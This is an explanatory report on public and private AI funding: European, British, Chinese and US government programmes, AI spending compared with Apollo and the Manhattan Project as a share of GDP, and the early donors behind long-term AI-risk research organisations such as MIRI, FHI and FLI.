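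In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Companies and private investors had pledged three-quarters of it. The Commission said its own first contributions would come from existing programs, including the Horizon Europe research fund. Little of the €200 billion was therefore new public money, and some of it may have gone to AI anyway. The plan's most concrete part was €20 billion for a few very large computing centers, which governments and companies would fund together.

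In 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Labour government shelved it in August 2024, along with £500 million for AI computing, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside. In June 2025 Labour promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in the same city. Adding the two Edinburgh announcements together would give more than £1.5 billion for what is effectively one project. By contrast, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol cost £225 million and opened to researchers in 2025.

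### China's guidance funds

Much of China's public AI money buys shares in companies through guidance funds, so a count of grants or contracts would not include it. A national or local government agency sets up each fund as a partnership and keeps a veto over its investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. A guidance fund can invest in companies directly or put money into other funds, which then choose the companies. Nearly three-quarters of the money goes through these other funds.

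Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) produced the $184 billion estimate for AI firms, which covers 2000 to 2023, in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They combined two databases of investment deals with China's company register, which lists the shareholders of more than 80 million firms. They identified 1,863 government funds with $912 billion, then followed the money through up to four layers of funds until it reached a business that sells goods or services. The money they traced this way accounted for more than 90 percent of the total. They then searched the firms' official business descriptions for AI terms and found 9,623 AI firms that had received money.

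The last step is the weakest because the search terms were so broad. They included "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning", and they matched 1.4 million Chinese firms, far more than anyone would normally call AI companies. If a maker of factory equipment mentioned automation, all the state's investment in that company counted as AI. The $184 billion figure is therefore probably too high for AI in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't measure research spending. Beraja and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the Chinese government spent up to $10 billion on AI research and development in 2018.

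Government venture investing in China began to grow rapidly in 2014. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) attributes this growth to a change in the country's budget law. If nearly all the $184 billion was invested from 2014 on, the average was about $20 billion a year.

Chinese guidance funds often raise less money than announced. By 2022 officials had set up 2,107 of these funds with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, but the funds had raised $940 billion, according to CSET's *In & Out of China*.

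The $138 billion figure for the state venture fund that China announced in March 2025 is a target. The head of China's planning agency said the fund should attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and the private sector, according to the Shanghai government's *Fresh measures set to help create new growth drivers* (2025). When the fund opened in December, the central government put in 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), a tenth of the target. The plan is to invest over ten years and sell the stakes over another ten, according to Zhu's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (2025). The fund's listed fields are chips, quantum technology, medicine, brain-computer interfaces and aerospace. Three regional funds had registered by the end of the year, and China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation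 firms* (2025) put each at more than 50 billion yuan.

If the new fund reaches its full target and AI firms get 23 percent of it, the same share they got of earlier guidance fund investment, they would receive about $3.3 billion a year for ten years. Their share of the central government's money alone would be about $330 million a year. Either amount would be a modest addition to what guidance funds were already investing.

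China has made a larger commitment to chips, which AI needs, through a state fund known as the Big Fund. The fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $98 billion in total, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. But chips also go into phones and cars, and some of this money may already be counted in the guidance fund total.

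### American ambitions and budgets

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, proposed that the government double its spending on civilian AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The schedule called for $8 billion in 2024. The AI Index's count for that year was only $5.9 billion, even though it includes defense.

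Congress and the agencies paid for smaller programs instead. In 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a multiyear campaign of more than $2 billion that included programs already under way. NSF began funding National AI Research Institutes in 2020, each led by a university and devoted to a subject such as farming or education. There are now 29. One recent round provided $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners, according to NSF.

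The commission also supported a national computing service for researchers who could not afford their own chips. In January 2023 a government task force designed one, the National AI Research Resource, and estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. NSF started a pilot a year later, relying heavily on computing that other agencies and companies contributed. Three years after the task force reported, AAU still described the service as a pilot.

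Since 2025, defenders of public research have put much of their effort into resisting cuts. NSF and the Energy Department's Office of Science fund much of US basic research in computing and the physical sciences.

| Budget year | NSF ($ billion) | Energy Department's Office of Science ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 9.06 | 8.24 |
| 2026, White House request | 3.90 | 7.09 |
| 2026, enacted | 8.75 | 8.40 |
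| 2027, White House request | 4.0 | 7.1 |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from AGU, a society of earth and space scientists (2026). NSF's 2025 budget included $234 million for construction that President Trump later canceled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Excluding that money, the 2026 cut was about 1 percent. The 2027 requests come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) and, for the Office of Science, from AAU.

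In the first of these requests, the White House sought to keep AI and quantum research at current levels while shrinking the rest of NSF, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026. The White House asked for nearly the same reduction again in April, and AAU says this request included substantial cuts to NSF's AI programs.

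Approved funding can reach researchers late. According to Scientific American, members of Congress questioned the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants.

### The Genesis Mission

The White House has emphasized the Genesis Mission, which it launched in November 2025 under the Energy Department. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, so most of its research applies AI rather than studying AI itself. By October 2026 it had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

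The Genesis Mission had no defined budget at first. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, companies have committed $2.5 billion, and the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in the Energy Department. These sums total more than $8.7 billion, but little of this is clearly new public money.

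Congress had not passed any 2027 money for the program by late November, so the agencies must be relying on budgets they already have or hope to get. The companies are contributing computing, access to models and other help rather than grants. According to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026), the $1.2 billion would have come from funds Congress approved for infrastructure and climate projects under President Biden. The same request would have cut the Office of Science's budget by about $1.3 billion. Together, the two proposals would have moved money toward AI and quantum computing without increasing the total.

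Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Temporary funding at 2026 levels runs out on December 11, 2026. Darío Gil, who directs the program, told Wilkinson that it is "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to the program (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

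Individual awards are much smaller than the headline sums and easier to verify. Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that in October the department announced $159 million for larger second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers.

### Should governments pay for more AI research?

People who want more public research hope it will make up for the secrecy and commercial priorities of company laboratories. A funding agency can require grant holders to publish and can pay for work that matters to patients, schools or regulators. Researchers who don't depend on AI companies for their pay are also freer to criticize them.

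History supports part of this case, since public agencies funded AI for decades before it made money. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator makes this point about NSF in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. He welcomes Genesis but does not think it can replace NSF, because NSF and the department running Genesis do different work. Even if an AI program speeds up today's science, people still have to do the basic research that later programs will build on.

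There is also weak evidence that good proposals go unfunded. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that Genesis chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in eighteen. But a new program with a famous name will attract many poor applications, and nobody has published how many of the rejected ones deserved money. Some advocates of more funding also stand to gain from it. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which wants at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in 2028, represents scientists who would receive the money.

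Skeptics reply that public money is too small to matter. NSF's $700 million a year would have covered less than a week of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Even the security commission's $32 billion would be less than OpenAI and Anthropic together are likely to spend on research computing this year. No government program now planned in the United States or Europe could keep pace with the companies in training the largest models.

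The scale of company spending on AI is a good argument against governments trying to match it, but most public research does not need to. The median federal AI grant is about $304,000, enough for a small team to test existing models, study their effects on people or develop a new theory. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, exposed the biases of commercial face recognition without building a large model. The argument is much stronger against publicly funded research that requires training a leading model from scratch, or access to one that its maker keeps private.

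Skeptics also argue that public spending can displace private spending. A government may pay for work that a company would have done anyway. Because AI chips are in short supply, a government order may also delay another buyer's, and a larger research budget can raise salaries before universities have trained more researchers. The objection is serious for a sudden increase in spending, but less so for a gradual one that also funds students.

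Some evidence from China points in the other direction. Among AI firms with both state and private investors, 71 percent received state money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when the government had picked the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund, especially if the firm had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think investors treated the government's choice as useful information. But the order of investment doesn't prove that private investors would otherwise have stayed away, since officials may have picked firms that were about to attract them.

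Firms with state backing increased their software output by about 500 percent by the end of 2023, faster than firms with private backing. But they started from a much lower level, and the privately backed firms still produced more in total. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* concludes that it is still unclear whether the results justify the cost. The study covers investments in companies, which can attract other investors in a way that university grants usually do not.

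Independence from companies may be the hardest benefit for public funding to deliver. Nvidia is providing $77 million of the $152 million for the Allen Institute's open models, slightly more than NSF. The national computing pilot and Genesis both rely on computing from companies whose products some researchers will want to criticize. This help stretches a small budget, but researchers who depend on a company's chips have a reason to be careful about what they publish. Governments can reduce the problem by buying computing themselves and letting independent scientists decide who uses it, although at current prices they would get far less of it.

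## AI spending compared with Apollo, the Manhattan Project and other large programmes

Journalists and investors often compare the AI boom with famous twentieth-century public programs such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. AI spending in 2026, including everything companies build for AI, is several times larger as a share of American output than spending on either program was in its biggest year. AI research alone probably takes about the same share as those programs did, or a smaller one.

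The table shows sums in 2025 dollars, adjusted using consumer prices, except for the AI rows, which are in 2026 dollars. It also shows each year's spending as a share of that year's US GDP.

| Program | Total cost | Biggest year | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $39 billion | $17 billion (1944) | 0.42% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | about $250 billion | $33 billion (1966) | 0.46% (1964) |
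| Human Genome Project, American share, 1990–2003 | about $6 billion | $0.8 billion (2003) | 0.004% |
| All federal research and development | – | $132 billion (1964) | 1.86% |
| Interstate highways, 1957–1991 | roughly $700 billion | about $37 billion (1970) | about 0.4% |
| Railroads, 1870–1890 | very roughly $150 billion | – | 2.24% (average) |
| Telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | $1.2–1.6 trillion | $230–290 billion (2000) | 1.2–1.5% |
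| AI capital spending in the United States, 2026 | – | $581 billion | 1.8% |
| AI research by OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | – | about $65 billion | 0.2% |

### Where the older figures come from

Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost of the first atomic bombs at about $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time, including $939 million in 1944. Stine's total is $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $33 billion in today's dollars. This is lower than the $39 billion in the table because it is based on a different price index.

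Apollo has the best spending records of these programmes. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* gives its costs for each budget year. They total $25.8 billion, within 1.6 percent of the figure NASA reported to Congress. Adding the Gemini flights and the robotic probes that prepared the way brings the total to $28 billion. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, the $25.8 billion is about $250 billion. Dreier's inflation-adjusted figure is $298 billion. For its conversions, the Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* uses NASA's own index for aerospace projects, whose costs have risen faster than household prices. Apollo spending peaked in dollars in 1967 but as a share of GDP in 1964, because the economy was growing quickly.

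The Human Genome Project, which read the full sequence of human DNA, was tiny by comparison. It was the most ambitious biology project up to that time, and the American government spent about $2.7 billion on it in 1991 dollars. At its height, annual spending was about $40 for every $1 million of US GDP.

A single project is a poor comparison for a whole industry, so the table also includes total federal spending on research and development in 1964, when it peaked as a share of GDP. Most of that money went to defense and space. AI capital spending is now about the same share of GDP as all federal research and development was in 1964.

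The infrastructure figures are much rougher. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares the AI boom with American canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications. Its railroad figure is an average of 2.24 percent of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Adjusted for consumer prices, those 21 years of railroad building cost less than the four large cloud companies spent in the third quarter of 2026, because the economy was so much smaller then.

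A March draft by Van Nieuwerburgh puts spending on the interstates at an average of 1.6 percent of GDP from 1956 to 1973, which is too high. American GDP over those 18 years added up to about $14.3 trillion, so 1.6 percent would be about $228 billion. The last official estimate of the whole system's cost, made in 1991, was $128.9 billion. The 1.6 percent probably includes other road building. Around 1970 Congress authorized about $4 billion a year for the interstates. With the states' one-tenth share added, that was about 0.4 percent of GDP.

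Economists also disagree about the size of the telecom boom because they define it differently. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts its peak at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000, while Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use about 1.5 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh raised the estimate of its average from 0.8 percent in the March draft to 1.10 percent in September.

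### AI's share of GDP in 2026

The 1.8 percent in the table is Goldman Sachs' estimate of American AI investment, and it assumes a GDP of about $32.5 trillion for 2026:

$581 billion ÷ $32.5 trillion = 1.8 percent

Other economists' estimates for roughly the same period range from 1.3 to 3.5 percent of GDP, depending mainly on how much ordinary computing they include. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) gives two of these estimates. The first includes all spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment, which is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. The second counts only spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend. That excess was 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. The other 1.2 percent is roughly what American businesses would have spent without the AI boom.

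Epoch AI, which applies the same trend only to computers, has to estimate spending on networking equipment separately because the official series mixes data center switches with telephone networks. Arista has 19 percent of the world market for data center Ethernet switches, and Epoch uses its sales to estimate that the whole market was about $36 billion a year in late 2025. It assigns 70 percent of that to the United States and adds a second type of switch sold by Nvidia. The Ethernet part comes to about $25 billion, less than 0.1 percent of GDP, so even a large error in it would hardly change the result. The computer estimate affects the result far more, and it has some independent support, because since mid-2023 computer spending has grown in step with imports of graphics processors and with Nvidia's sales to American customers.

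Wachter and Wachter add up the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle forecast for 2026. The total is $755 billion, or 2.4 percent of US GDP, up from 0.6 percent in 2022. They warn that these percentages compare worldwide spending with American output. On the other hand, the total leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and the smaller companies that rent out AI computing, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

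Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) reaches 3.5 percent by adding all software investment, which was more than $750 billion a year. Much of that software has little to do with AI, so the figure is only an upper limit.

| What the measure counts | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|
| Computers, communications equipment and data centers above trend (Furman) | 1.3% |
| Estimated AI investment in the United States (Goldman Sachs) | 1.8% |
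| Five companies' worldwide capital spending (Wachter and Wachter) | 2.4% |
| All computers, communications equipment and data centers (Furman) | 2.5% |
| All computers, data centers and software (Apricitas) | 3.5% |

The 1.3 and 1.8 percent estimates are the fairest to compare with earlier booms, since both are meant to exclude spending unrelated to AI. By these estimates, AI spending is at or above the telecom boom's peak and below the railroads' long-run average.

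### Counting research alone

Nobody publishes a total for AI research, but the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic give a starting point. The two companies are on course to spend about $43 billion on research computing in 2026. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's whole research and development bill, including salaries, was about one and a half times its research computing. If the same ratio holds for OpenAI, the two will spend about $65 billion on research:

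$43 billion × 1.5 = about $65 billion

$65 billion ÷ $32.5 trillion = 0.2 percent

Adjusted for consumer prices, that is about twice Apollo's biggest year and nearly four times the Manhattan Project's. As a share of the economy, it is less than half of either programme's peak. Reaching Apollo's 0.46 percent would take about $150 billion, so the rest of the American industry would need to spend another $85 billion on AI research. That is possible, given that Alphabet and Meta together reported more than $90 billion of research and development spending in 2024, though not all of it was for AI.

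Even $150 billion would be only about a quarter of the roughly $600 billion that the federal government's 1964 research share would come to today.

### How popular comparisons go wrong

A widely copied table puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9 percent of GDP in 1945. That is almost exactly the project's total cost, about $2 billion, divided by that year's GDP of $228 billion. In 1945 alone, the project spent $610 million, or 0.27 percent of GDP. The same table puts Apollo at 0.7 percent in 1966, which matches NASA's entire budget. Apollo alone took 0.41 percent. Both mistakes make the older programs look larger relative to AI.

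Some writers instead add up each program's yearly shares of output. Apollo's shares for 1960 to 1968 add up to about 2.5 percent, so nine years of work cost about 2.5 percent of one average year's output. The railroads' shares add up to 47 percent. This is a fair way to compare completed programs, although a program scores higher simply by lasting longer. Comparing a sum of several years with AI's share for one year is a mistake, because it would make Apollo look bigger than the AI build-out. The five companies' shares for capital spending from 2022 to 2026 already add up to about 5.5 percent.

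Most headlines err in the other direction, overstating AI spending relative to earlier programmes. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) reports that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, more than the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the International Space Station combined. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is between three projects and every AI deal in the world, including purchases of existing companies. A whole industry should be compared with a whole research system, and twelve years of federal research at the 1964 rate would also have cost about $1.6 trillion in 2025 dollars.

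Writers also mix averages, peaks and forecasts. Columbia Business School, describing Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, reported that AI investment could average 2.8 percent of GDP, more than railroad investment "at its peak". The draft's 2.4 percent for the railroads was a 25-year average, and some single years were much higher, including 1870, at 6 percent in the copied table.

By September, Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for AI had risen to 3.63 percent, or $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Economy* concluded from it that AI is already the largest infrastructure build in American history, although most of those eight years are still to come. The projection assumes that companies will finish 183 gigawatts of new data centers by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt, and work on another 117 gigawatts that will open later. Spending in 2026 is well below the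 projected average on every measure limited to AI.

The projection and the railroad figure also cover different things. Van Nieuwerburgh told an interviewer that the historical figures were calculated on different bases, and that the one for railroads could be an underestimate, since it leaves out the trains themselves. The AI figure includes chips, the closest equivalent to locomotives in a data center. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. Without it, the projected 3.63 percent would fall to about 1.2 percent, roughly half the railroads' share.

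Estimates of how the AI boom compares with the dot-com boom differ because they cover different spending and different years. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, found that AI investment had risen by about 1 percent of GDP, half as much as investment rose in the dot-com years. Slok's figures show data center spending rising by 2.5 percentage points of GDP between 2023 and 2027, against 0.4 for telecom in the late 1990s. The bulletin measured AI investment up to mid-2025 and counted all business spending on computers and software in the 1990s. Slok counted only telecom networks for the 1990s and included forecasts for 2026 and 2027. The bulletin is probably right that the dot-com boom went far beyond telecom networks, but its AI figure is out of date.

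### A large share with a small effect on growth

People also confuse AI's share of GDP with its contribution to growth. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. Both figures can be true, because a small part of the economy that expands quickly accounts for nearly all the growth when most of the rest stands still. Furman warned against concluding that the economy would have stalled without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the lost growth.

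Imports reduce the effect further. When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, statisticians add the purchase to GDP as investment and subtract it as an import. Furman estimates that about 75 percent of the extra spending goes abroad. The share is nearly 90 percent for computers but only about 10 percent for construction. Imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of the 1.3 percent of GDP. A simulation on the Federal Reserve's economic model suggests that the build-out by itself has raised American GDP by only 0.3 percent.

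Apollo's contractors were mostly American, so nearly all of its spending counted toward American output. Share of GDP still measures how much of the country's resources a program takes up, but for AI it is a much weaker indicator of how many Americans the program employs.

### Does AI belong with science or with infrastructure?

Taxpayers paid for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the American part of the genome project, while private investors paid for most of the railroads and nearly all of the telecom boom. The government supported the transcontinental railroad with land grants and long-term loans, according to a Brookings article on public support for AI infrastructure. An OpenAI executive suggested a federal guarantee for the AI industry's borrowing but retreated after heavy criticism. For now, AI is funded mostly by private investors, as the railroads were, with an even smaller share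 of public money.

Losses would also fall as they did after the railroad and telecom booms, on shareholders first and then on lenders. Lenders are more exposed than the technology companies' accounts show, because the companies pay for most of the chips themselves while outside investors borrow to put up the buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of those buildings and their power supply. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have more than $200 billion of loans to AI-related companies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the funds charge these companies about the same interest rates as other borrowers, although shareholders have priced in exceptional profits. They conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much.

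An end to the AI boom would still do the public some harm. In the earlier investment booms that the bulletin examined, growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower in the year after the boom. Furman's simulation shows a milder effect for AI, with growth about half a point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, even if AI shares also lose their gains. If Apollo had failed, taxpayers would have borne the whole cost, but pension savings would not have been threatened.

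AI equipment wears out much sooner than earlier infrastructure. After the railroad and telecom crashes, new owners could buy track and fiber cheaply and use them for decades. Google expects its data centers to last between 7 and 40 years but its servers only six. Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment and $2.6 billion for the building and power supply. Replacing the computing equipment every six years would cost more than $900 million a year, compared with about $100 million a year for the rest if it lasted 25 years. After a slump of several years, the buildings and power lines would therefore still be useful, but the chips would be close to obsolete. AI also differs in this respect from laboratory research, which uses up its equipment but keeps the results.

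Publication is a limited test of whether a programme counts as science. The Manhattan Project kept nearly everything secret, and people still call it science. The Human Genome Project put new DNA sequences online within a day for anyone to use. Leading AI companies published freely until about 2020 and now keep many of their methods secret. Secrecy does reduce what the money buys, because several companies have to pay for similar experiments to learn the same thing.

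The biggest difference between AI spending and the earlier programmes is in their goals. Apollo had to land people on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, and the genome project had to read about three billion letters of DNA by 2005, which it did two years early. Once those programmes met their goals, their budgets fell. OpenAI and its rivals want to build artificial general intelligence, but they have no agreed test for it, and none of them plans to stop spending after achieving it. Railroad companies also kept building as long as they expected more traffic.

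### The case for "the largest scientific investment ever"

The Manhattan Project is the best argument for counting data centers as scientific spending. Through 1945, about 63 percent of its money went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and 21 percent to the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4 percent. If the production facilities count as scientific spending because the project could not have worked without them, data centers for training AI should count too. Researchers learn what a larger model can do mainly by building one, much as physicists need a larger accelerator to study heavier particles.

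Counted this way, AI spending is far larger than that of any earlier program. The four large cloud companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, nearly three times the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Apollo program. Supporters of this comparison can also exclude buildings and cite $65 billion of research at two companies, about twice what Apollo cost in its biggest year.

### The case that most of it is ordinary construction

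Skeptics reply that Oak Ridge had no customers, because its plants made material for one weapon and could not have been rented out for anything else. Most AI data centers earn money by running finished models, storing files and hosting websites. A company that buys standard servers to meet rising demand is like an electricity company building another power station, however advanced the servers are.

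The large technology companies' spending on AI is a commercial bet, whereas NASA did not need Apollo to recover its costs. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow along with their spending. Working backward from the spending forecast for 2027, they calculate that the companies must expect AI to become about 2.7 times as productive. This calculation assumes that managers are investing rationally, which people who see a bubble doubt.

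AI companies may also keep more of the gains than earlier builders could. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* points out that electric utilities sold power at regulated rates and could not charge a factory more for using it profitably. Most of the benefit of electrification therefore went to the utilities' customers. No regulator sets the price of AI models, which makes the build-out look even less like publicly funded science, whose results anyone may use. However, strong competition among AI companies could hold prices down as regulation did for electricity.

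Skeptics have the stronger case against counting all AI capital spending as science, because the Manhattan Project is a precedent only for counting equipment that researchers use. The fairest rule is to count spending on chips in proportion to the share of time they are used for research. OpenAI and Anthropic use between half and three-quarters of their computing for research, but they use only a small part of what the cloud companies are building.

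By that rule, AI is probably the most expensive research effort on a single subject in any one year, after adjusting for consumer prices. It has not been shown to take a larger share of the economy than Apollo or the Manhattan Project did, and it is far smaller than all federal research in 1964. The industry would overtake Apollo's share if it spent about $150 billion a year on research in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic alone could pass that amount in 2027 if their compute spending keeps tripling or quadrupling each year.

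## 2000 to 2022: wealthy donors begin to fund work on long-term AI risk

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old writer on future technology, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Over the next few years Yudkowsky concluded that a machine far more intelligent than people might not share human morality. The institute later concentrated on making such machines safe, and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

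Established funders had little reason to pay for work on long-term AI risk. Companies could not sell the results, and the AI of the time was far too weak to escape anyone's control. Government agencies mostly funded AI that served a military or scientific purpose. Universities rewarded papers in established journals, and the subject had no agreed methods. This left the funding to individuals who found the argument for the work convincing and could spend their own money on it.

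One early group did find a place in a university. In 2005 the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for the philosopher Nick Bostrom to start the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a long conflict with the philosophy faculty, which valued papers in prestigious journals more than the institute did. Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into their account. The university stopped FHI from hiring in late 2020, and the institute closed in 2024. Its managers were partly to blame, since former staff say they neglected relations with the university. When it closed, its biggest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari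 Tuna.

MIRI's first major donor was the investor Peter Thiel, who matched up to $100,000 of other people's gifts in the winter of 2005 to 2006. His foundation eventually gave $1.6 million, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) reports that the institute raised about $1.66 million in the year from March 2013. More than half came from three men: $525,000 from the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from Thiel and $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn. None came from grant-making organizations. Of the roughly 35 larger donors MIRI asked how they had discovered it, 21 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI had great difficulty finding donors who did not already know these ideas.

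### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Soon afterward Elon Musk, who had praised Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence*, promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. This was nearly six times the $1.75 million that AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates MIRI and FHI spent on AI risk in 2014, when the two did almost all the work on it.

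FLI invited researchers to apply for the first $6 million, and about 300 teams asked for a total of about $100 million (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Musk's terms made the money hard to use because FLI had to pay out exactly $2 million in each of three years. If it funded a one-year project, it would have money left over in the later years that it could not give to anyone else. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million, which let FLI support shorter projects and all the proposals that reviewers considered strongest.

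The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the awards at $6.5 million for 37 projects. Three tried to teach AI systems what people want by having them observe human behavior. Others studied how AI could explain its decisions, how to keep weapons under human control and how AI would affect the economy. The largest award, £1 million, went to FHI and a Cambridge center for policy and technical research. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for later.

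The program brought university computer scientists into the field, but some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew after FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why few of the projects involved deep learning.

### Open Philanthropy becomes the largest funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which donations do the most good. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and soon made much larger grants than the one to FLI.

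Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020, the last to cover two years. It also gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. In 2021 it gave $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

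A few large grants made up most of the money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which analyzes the main funders' grant databases, puts Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant at $1.67 million and its median at $257,000. These figures include some grants made after 2022.

### Cryptocurrency fortunes

Tallinn, who had made his money from Skype, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. According to the same analysis, it has given about $53 million to AI safety, including about $30 million in 2023. That leaves at most $23 million for its first four years. Tallinn also gave directly. Fortune (2020) reported that he donated Ether and Bitcoin worth about $750,000 to Faculty, a London AI company in which his investment firm owned nearly 9 percent.

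By then several other donors were giving cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the Ethereum network, gave MIRI about $4 million in 2021. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million the same year, slightly more than the total Open Philanthropy had given it by July 2022.

Buterin's far larger gift to FLI in 2021 consisted of cryptocurrency valued at $665 million, more than any estimate of what the whole field had spent up to then. FLI could not necessarily sell it for that much, because selling a large amount of a little-traded currency drives down the price. Donated cryptocurrency can also rise in value. By March 2014, MIRI had sold a quarter of McCaleb's $525,000 gift for $227,000, a rate at which the whole gift would have brought in about $900,000. *An Overview* leaves the $665 million out of its yearly totals because including it would make 2021 look like a year of enormous research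 spending.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried seemed likely to become the field's largest donor. His fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was once estimated at more than $22 billion, about three times what Moskovitz had in late 2022, and he said he would give it all away. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away $100 million to $1 billion in its first year (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*).

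The fund involved more people in choosing grants, although all its money came from one business. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and usually approved or rejected their suggestions within 72 hours. It also received more than 1,700 applications in three weeks and funded 69 of them.

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI. By September it had committed $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). Most of this went to other causes, such as preventing pandemics and promoting effective altruism. *An Overview* estimates that AI safety projects received about $32 million between February and August, including $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant.

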